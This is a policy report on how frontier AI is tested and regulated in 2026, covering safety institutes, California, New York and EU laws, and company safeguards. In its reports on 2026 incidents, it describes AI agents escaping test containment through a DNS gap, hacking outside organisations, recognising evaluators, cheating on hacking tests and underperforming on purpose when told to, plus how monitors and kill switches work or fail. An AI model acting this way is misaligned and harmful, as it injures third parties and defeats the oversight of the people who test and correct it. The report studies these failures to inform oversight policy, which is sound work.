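Private testing has the same problem. Anthropic found four incidents in evaluations built by one outside partner, which had told the company's models that they had no internet access when a setup error had connected them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day as UK AISI. Closing a state institute would therefore not remove the danger of accidents during tests if private evaluators took over its work, but it might remove an evaluator that tells the public about them.

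### What a state tester adds, and what it can miss

A government's classified knowledge matters most for biology and cyberattacks, where testers may need to know which missing step stops real attackers. Government staff can also pass findings to people who need them. The UK government says it uses UK AISI's results in its daily dealings with AI companies and national security partners.

A state body can also compare different companies' models. A developer can test its rivals' public products, but those rivals are unlikely to let it switch off their safeguards. UK AISI could do so for both Anthropic and OpenAI models in its July exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3%). This gap is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it appears, because the runs were not independent.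 One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

A state tester still needs the developer's consent for access, but its income doesn't come from the company whose model it is testing.

Time is a more basic constraint, because even the 30 days allowed under the American order of June 2026 may be too short for some dangerous behaviour to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before giving its own staff wide use of Mythos, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards. It argues for releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use, as well as testing them before release. An institute that sees a model only shortly before its public launch would also miss whatever the model does inside the company.

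Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name, as well as one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In a milder case at OpenAI, some early versions of Astra used the name of a hidden setting in a biology test to work out how many correct answers each question had.

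A model that deliberately does badly on tests would be worse, because a dangerous system could then pass as a weak one. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations without getting caught, it was able to do so. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to, but it does mean that the monitors can't rule it out. Reassuring test results are therefore weaker evidence than worrying ones, although even bad behaviour is ambiguous if the model treated the situation as fictional.

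### Ball's case, and private evaluators

Some opponents of heavy AI regulation want to keep the institutes. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued for saving the American one in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional. On Trump's first day back in office, a government memo had suggested that agencies consider dismissing recent hires, who made up nearly all of the institute's staff. The institute's staff were not dismissed, but the episode raised the question of whether the institute should survive.

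Ball argues that if a government exists partly to protect people from epidemics and large attacks, it should know whether a new AI model makes them easier to cause. The institute already had skilled staff and testing agreements with the leading companies, so he thought replacing it would be a lot of trouble for no gain. Because it had no regulatory powers, he was mostly unworried about what officials might do with it. He thought its budget should grow.

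He distinguishes measuring a danger from restricting a technology. He believes onerous rules on models could backfire even if the catastrophic risks are real, so someone could accept his whole case and still repeal every law on frontier AI. His case is weaker if testing has no effect without a law behind it. In 2025 OpenAI fixed the problems the institutes found without a law requiring it to, but none of the fixes required it to give up much. There is no public example of a developer abandoning a profitable release because of an institute's voluntary test.

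One reply to Ball is that private evaluators could do this work, and they already do much of it. Irregular tested Astra's hacking skills, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's knowledge of biology and whether its safeguards blocked harmful requests. Ball himself expects the economy to need many private evaluators, for instance to tell a hospital whether an AI system can handle its records, with the institute supplying tools and guidelines. A commenter on his essay wanted the institute to have an even narrower role, with existing regulators paying private firms for tests except in industries critical to national security.

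That division of labour could work for most commercial uses but is less convincing for catastrophic risks. Private evaluators hired by a developer depend on it for business, and private firms generally can't use secret intelligence to decide what to test for. Governments could avoid both problems by hiring contractors and giving them security clearance. But they would still need staff who could tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and employing those staff would mean rebuilding much of an institute. Removing UK AISI or its American counterpart would therefore leave a lot of testing in place but lose some of the most valuable testing.

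### Is it worth the money?

American agencies value a life saved by a safety rule at about $10 million. This figure adds up what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025) applies this value to the danger that AI kills everyone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than US annual output per person.

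The same value gives a break-even point for a testing institute. If everyone died, the loss counting only the 330 million Americans would be 330 million × $10 million, or $3.3 quadrillion. The American institute's yearly budget is $10 million, so it pays for itself if a year of its work cuts the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in a billion. Counting people in other countries and future generations would make the required cut even smaller.

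| Yearly cost | American deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in its probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (the American institute) | 330 million | 3 in a billion |
| $80 million (roughly the British budget) | 330 million | 24 in a billion |
| $1 billion (invented figure that includes delayed releases) | 330 million | 300 in a billion |
| $10 million | 1 million | 1 in a million |

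The third row matters because an institute's budget doesn't include the staff time developers spend on tests or the longer wait customers may face for a useful model. Even so, if the chance of extinction is 1%, testing that costs $1 billion would need to cut that risk by only about 1 part in 33,000 to break even.

The effect of testing could be zero, so these tiny thresholds do not prove that it is worthwhile. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how strongly extra spending reduces the risk, the size of the risk, and the value of a life measured in years of consumption. With his cautious figures, this comes to 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. If the first number is zero, the right budget is zero. Jones finds that spending is not worthwhile in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

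Suppose again that the risk is 1%, and that a year of testing has a one-in-a-million chance of prompting a change that halves it. The expected reduction is 5 in a billion, which is worth more than the American institute's budget. But if accidents during tests added 6 in a billion, the institute would do net harm even if it cost nothing. Because the budget is so small compared with the possible loss, the institute's value depends less on its cost than on whether testing improves what developers build and release.

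## What laws require of AI developers, and whether they change conduct

An AI safety institute needs a developer's consent to test a model, but some developers now have legal duties. Laws on frontier AI are in force in California and the European Union, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted one too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The California, New York and EU laws mostly require a company to write down what it does about danger, and none requires approval before it trains or releases a model. These laws therefore lower the threat only if companies build, guard or release models differently as a result.

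### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to:

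- publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played, no later than the release of each new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger;
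- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for going to the attorney general or a federal authority.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few actions by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

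The law sets no minimum level of safety. In an analysis, the California Assembly called an earlier draft a "light-touch approach" that prescribed no particular standards for companies' plans. A company decides what to promise in its framework and must then keep those promises. It can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. The threshold for being large is based on revenue, not investment, so a start-up that had raised billions but sold little could fail to report an incident without facing this fine.

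### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version borrows the thresholds and much of the wording of California's SB 53. It is stricter in several places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will enforce the details, and those developers must tell it who owns them. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. That power may matter more than the deadlines, because SB 53 gives no agency similarly broad power.

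The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. All of them must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models.

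These duties began in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commission can demand evaluations, restrict a model's access to the market, and fine a company for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

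| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
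| Can the authority restrict a model? | No | No | Yes |

The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. But the American laws make more information public. DWT (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety disclosures, while the equivalent EU disclosures go to regulators.

### Models used only inside a company

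All three laws are weaker for models that a company does not release. Both American laws require a company to publish a report only when it makes a model available to someone else. The company must still explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model getting around its overseers. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months.

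These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws. In California, a company can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing, while New York requires its office to agree to any such change.

The definition of a reportable incident leaves a bigger gap. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (its trained parameters), counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a frontier model, the developer would therefore not have to report it to California unless somebody was hurt or the damage became catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

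This gap mattered within seven months of the law taking effect. In July 2026 OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the best-known loss-of-control incident so far, in which its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

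EU law has a similar limit because its duties depend on a company putting a model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could argue that the model is excluded. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about loss of control, since a developer is likely to run its most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

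### Have companies changed what they do?

Published safety frameworks are poor evidence that SB 53 changed developers' conduct. According to the law's text, the major developers already published them voluntarily. A company can also meet the law's transparency report requirement by including the required information in the technical report it releases with a model. SB 53 probably made more difference to companies that had been publishing less. The main change for the major developers was that they could now be fined for breaking a published promise.

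The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a broken promise in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that rating to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

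A dispute like this can make a company take its own framework more seriously. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to avoid precise promises, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as requiring little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

The fines alone are also too small to matter much. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a product and cost a company $40 million in profit. If breaking it carries a 50% chance of the maximum $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $500,000, so breaking it saves the company an expected $39.5 million. Only bad publicity, lawsuits or opposition from its own staff could make that a bad decision. Under the EU's law, the same chance of a $300 million fine would cost an expected $150 million, so keeping the promise would be cheaper.

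California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, CBS News reported. In November he sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). He could act even though the hack fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident, because SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

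OpenAI has also changed its position on SB 53, which it had opposed. In August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The timing suggests that the hack persuaded OpenAI, or at least made opposition harder to defend. SB 53 probably helped a little by giving OpenAI something specific to propose amending.

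No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release or added a safeguard because of one of these laws. That doesn't prove the laws have had no effect, because a company would rarely announce that fear of a fine had changed its plans, and SB 53 is less than a year old. Some official evidence should come from the anonymised summaries of incident reports that California must publish from January 2027. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, though, because the definition of an incident excludes nearly everything short of injury.

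### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. In August 2026, it made its first regulatory move under the Act by sending questions about safety and transparency to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The EU's AI Office then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's tests had led to break-ins at three outside organisations. Both companies had given the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and used its legal power to send formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor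 the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

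The Act may not cover these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development work on a model before the model goes on the market. Both escapes happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

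The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the agents' attacks on real organisations count as such testing. The companies could answer that the Act is referring to planned trials outside a laboratory, and that nobody planned these attacks. The Commission's stronger argument is that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also helps a company less if the model it was testing was already on sale.

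*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act's research exceptions are limited and that work outside them must meet the Act's full requirements, even when the researchers are in the United States.

Much depends on how the Commission and the courts read these clauses. If the exemption covers every internal test, a company could run its most dangerous experiments with almost no duties under the Act until it was ready to sell. If the duty to manage risk covers development too, the EU could punish poor containment before a product exists. Even an inquiry that ended without a fine could make companies improve their containment. But both companies already had strong reasons to do that after the summer, so it would be hard to know how much of the improvement was due to the law.

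### Are weak laws worth passing?

People who want much stricter limits on AI disagree about whether laws like SB 53 are worth their effort. Michael Dickens (2026) presents both sides in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can show that it is safe, and he judges weaker rules by how much they lower the risk of extinction.

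He thinks the direct benefit is small. Compulsory testing might catch a catastrophic problem, but an AI capable of killing everyone could probably also fool the tests. Compulsory frameworks add little because most frontier companies already had them, and he expects companies to drop the frameworks when they become inconvenient. He sees more value in what weak laws make possible later. Whistleblower protections and published tests could reveal alarming behaviour and so create support for a pause. A ban would also require officials to know which companies can build advanced systems, and reporting rules are a way to start collecting that information.

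The main argument against campaigning for disclosure laws is that it takes time campaigners could spend on stricter laws, and politicians may afterwards feel that they have dealt with the problem. Dickens found inconclusive evidence on whether small regulations lead to bigger ones. His best evidence was a 1983 review of psychology experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one (the "foot-in-the-door" effect). The results were mixed, with some pointing the other way, and experiments on individuals are a poor guide to how legislatures behave.

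An invented example shows how much the answer depends on this unknown. Suppose a strict law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a year's campaign would give it a 5% chance of passing. On average, the campaign would cut the risk by 0.1 points. A weak law would cut the risk by only 0.05 points, but a year's campaign for it would succeed 60% of the time, directly cutting the risk by 0.03 points on average. Campaigning for the weak law is then the better use of the year only if passing it raises the chance of a strict law later by at least six percentage points. If passing it lowers that chance by more than 2.5 points, the weak law increases the risk overall.

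New York's final RAISE Act is weaker than the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. That bill required developers to take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no such duty, and its maximum penalty is a tenth as large. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers had already removed a requirement for independent auditors. Dickens's argument that campaigners gave up very little by supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither was competing with a stronger bill, is therefore not quite right for New York. But supporters of the original bill would have had to persuade a governor who had made her signature conditional on changes, so the realistic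 alternative may have been no law.

New York also offers the best support for the view that weak laws build regulatory capacity. It will have an office with staff, a secure income and the power to demand more information, and that office could apply a stricter law if one passed. California's arrangements are less promising because the state's required annual review of SB 53's definitions covers only which models and developers the law applies to. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which let the Hugging Face hack go unreported. Lawmakers would have to fix that definition themselves, although amending a law is usually easier than passing a new one.

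On balance, the laws look worth having. They cost little, make lying about catastrophic risk punishable, and give employees some protection. But they are a poor substitute for stricter rules, and the case for spending limited political effort on more of them depends on the idea that they lead to stricter rules later, which nobody has demonstrated.

### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In the United States, a single federal law could preempt both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

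In May 2025, before either law was final, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Dean Ball, who wanted to keep the American institute, favoured federal rules over state ones, as did Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein. All three accept that AI could cause disasters and that some targeted regulation is needed. Frazier opposed the RAISE Act, arguing that its terms were ambiguous, its fines could be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, the attorney general might use limited resources badly, and there might be too few qualified auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had made similar objections to SB 1047. They added that one state's rules would affect the whole industry, even though its attitude to risk may not represent the country's.

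Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, replied that nearly all of these criticisms apply to any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He considered the two bills better than the average AI bill on the points the critics raised, because they applied only to companies spending over $100 million on training, let those companies choose their own safeguards and barred private lawsuits. He argued that rejecting them made sense only if Congress was likely to pass something better, and he saw no sign of that under an administration hostile to AI safety rules. He also argued that a first state law can't create a patchwork, and that if later ones did, Congress could override them then.

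Events since have mostly supported Salib. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Congress has not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, so a ban would have left the country without the state laws or a federal replacement. He also predicted that states might copy one another, and New York rewrote its act to match much of California's.

Critics can still point to differences between the two states' laws. Wiley describes the RAISE Act as another unique state standard, mainly because of its 72-hour deadline, and New York's office may add rules that California lacks. But so far the differences are easy to manage, since a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Both states can also accept incident reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as their own, with New York asking only for a copy. Congress could therefore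 end duplicate reporting by creating a sufficiently strict federal system, without abolishing the state laws.

Trump's order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt such laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the duties states impose on developers remain unless Congress or a court removes them.

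### The federal proposals of 2026

Federal preemption could still lower the threat if the national law were stronger than what it replaced. A federal agency could have more money, better access to classified intelligence and a claim to speak for the whole country. Judging the draft Great American AI Act, OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules or any later proposal requires comparing the duties it would create with the state duties it would displace.

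OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation of frontier models, but officials could not block a release because of the result. This would improve on the voluntary review that Trump set up in June 2026, because careless companies could no longer decline to take part. Officials would learn about dangerous abilities before the public could use them, and might be able to act under other powers, as they did with export controls against Anthropic's models. A company that released a model after a bad result would also find it harder to claim later that it had not known about the danger.

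The evaluation would have little effect in the situations where a law is most needed. Companies already fix problems that are easy to fix, as OpenAI did after tests by the American and British institutes. A law is needed mainly when a model looks dangerous, fixing it would take months, and a competitor is about to release its own. In that situation, a company could complete the evaluation, receive an alarming result and launch anyway without breaking the law. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict a model's access to the market, though it has not yet done so to a frontier model.

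The power to block a model is also risky, because testers make mistakes and officials might use it to favour particular companies. A law could limit those risks by allowing only a short delay, requiring written reasons and giving the developer a quick appeal to a court. If officials had no power to delay a model, the value of a compulsory evaluation would depend heavily on who sees the result. Customers, insurers and legislators could respond to a published result. American officials' findings on American models, however, have mostly stayed secret since June 2026. If the results of compulsory evaluations also stayed secret, and the law requiring them overrode the states' disclosure rules, the public could end up knowing less about frontier models than it does now.

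## What AI companies do when no law requires it

If governments repealed their laws on frontier AI, companies could still choose to be careful, so the damage from repeal depends on how careful they would remain. Their record since 2023 gives some idea, because no law required most of the safety measures they took.

### Why a company might restrain itself

A catastrophe would harm an AI company's own staff, owners and business, though outsiders would bear most of the loss. Banks and governments may avoid a supplier whose AI agents break into other people's systems. Worried researchers can leave for a competitor, and a scandal can put off investors and the public.

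Executives also know that a visible failure may lead to stricter laws. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million, and the company expects it to be worth $30 million in customer trust and avoided accidents. On those figures alone, the company would skip it. But if skipping it also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a law that would cost the company $400 million, the safeguard saves another $40 million on average and is worth paying for. If the government credibly promises never to legislate, that extra saving disappears, and the company no longer has a financial reason to keep the safeguard.

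Companies may therefore be more careful now than they would be if they expected no regulation. Matthew Ferren had the prospect of regulation in mind when he predicted that the leading American companies would join the voluntary review of June 2026.

### Promises made and revised since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies had signed by the following summer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their weights. A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company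 had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its weights, because firms have good reasons to keep quiet about security.

OpenAI made a more expensive promise that same month, to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 the company dissolved the team, and Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that it had never delivered the computing power.

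Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The leading developers did publish frameworks, which required little of them. But the two best-known frameworks have become weaker on holding back models, which could require a large sacrifice. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly. Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, because it thought stopping alone would help nobody while competitors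 carried on.

Other changes made the companies easier to check. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and the evaluator METR reviews them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, from August, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

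A company that sets its own threshold can also decide whether a model has crossed it, often when it wants to release that model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because otherwise they will find excuses as a release approaches. He accepts that they must sometimes relax a rule, since a company that could never do so would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants them to have much better evidence for a change when a release is pending, and to accept some real sacrifices.

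### The containment failures of 2026

The first warning of the summer's containment failures came from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July. It describes a model built for long tasks that a limited number of staff had been using. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

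OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the same month. Anthropic then reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. After an outside partner's setup error, Anthropic's models had scanned public addresses, entered outside organisations' servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

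In early August, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system, again after an independent tester's configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

The disclosures reflect well on the companies. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic searched for incidents that two of the victims had missed. But outsiders know about these cases mainly because the companies looked for them and chose to publish. A less scrupulous company could have skipped the search without anyone knowing.

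Testing finished models more thoroughly would not have helped much. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the private evaluator Apollo Research, points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the model was finished. Apollo adds that much of the danger depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model inside the company. Outsiders who receive only the model can't examine those procedures.

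### Restraint that cost something

No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos from general release. It gave up revenue by doing so, because demand probably went well beyond the organisations it had selected. But caution was also in Anthropic's interest, because if criminals had used Mythos to break into banks, people would have known whose model it was. Companies have less reason to hold back a model when the harm would take longer to appear or be harder to trace to one developer.

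The companies responded to the containment failures with more expensive measures. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused training it considered non-essential. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided which kinds of work could safely resume.

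OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the fullest account of the time and computing power such measures take. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. It also added automated monitors that watch the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems for investigation. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

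The delay to products was shorter. OpenAI released Astra, the model that had prompted much of this concern, on 3 September, sixteen days after the announcement. By November, OpenAI was inviting METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date. Whether or not this was the run it had put on hold, it was again training at a larger scale within three months.

#### The pause of September 2026

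On 20 September an agent in training escaped onto the internet despite the new controls. OpenAI had given it a search task and a stored copy of the web to use instead of the live one. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the structured argument that its system was safe enough, had assumed the model could not access the live internet.

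The company's voluntary monitoring worked better than its containment. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. UK AISI, a state institute without dedicated monitoring, took three days to catch its own escape in July. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch failed, so noticing the problem quickly did not guarantee that staff could stop it quickly.

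OpenAI stopped the affected run the same day and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal. OpenAI also abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour, even though the old run had already penalised the model for escaping. Abandoning the run probably cost more than the pause, because the company gave up work it had already paid for.

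OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (software-based computers meant to keep programs isolated), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Staff must also review a model before colleagues can use it, and again before release.

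One remaining weakness of the monitoring is that it relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Research by Anthropic and others has shown that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

These pauses show that a leading developer will stop valuable work for a couple of weeks after an alarming failure, but not that it would stop for a year or before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI also decided by itself when it was safe to resume. The company was under legal pressure too, since the European Commission's enforcement powers had begun on 2 August and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Without that pressure, a company might have fixed the DNS gap and carried on training.

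### Evaluators inside the companies

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers this pilot. Participation was voluntary, and the companies approved what METR disclosed.

In September Dario Amodei promised to go further by giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies then signed the White House Accord, which also calls for outside evaluators but does not require such deep access.

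#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR's six-person team had started work. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

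METR's first major publication after the announcement gave Anthropic more control over what was published. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds, because publishing methods for automating AI research could intensify a race. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence it could not discuss. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check most of the evidence behind it.

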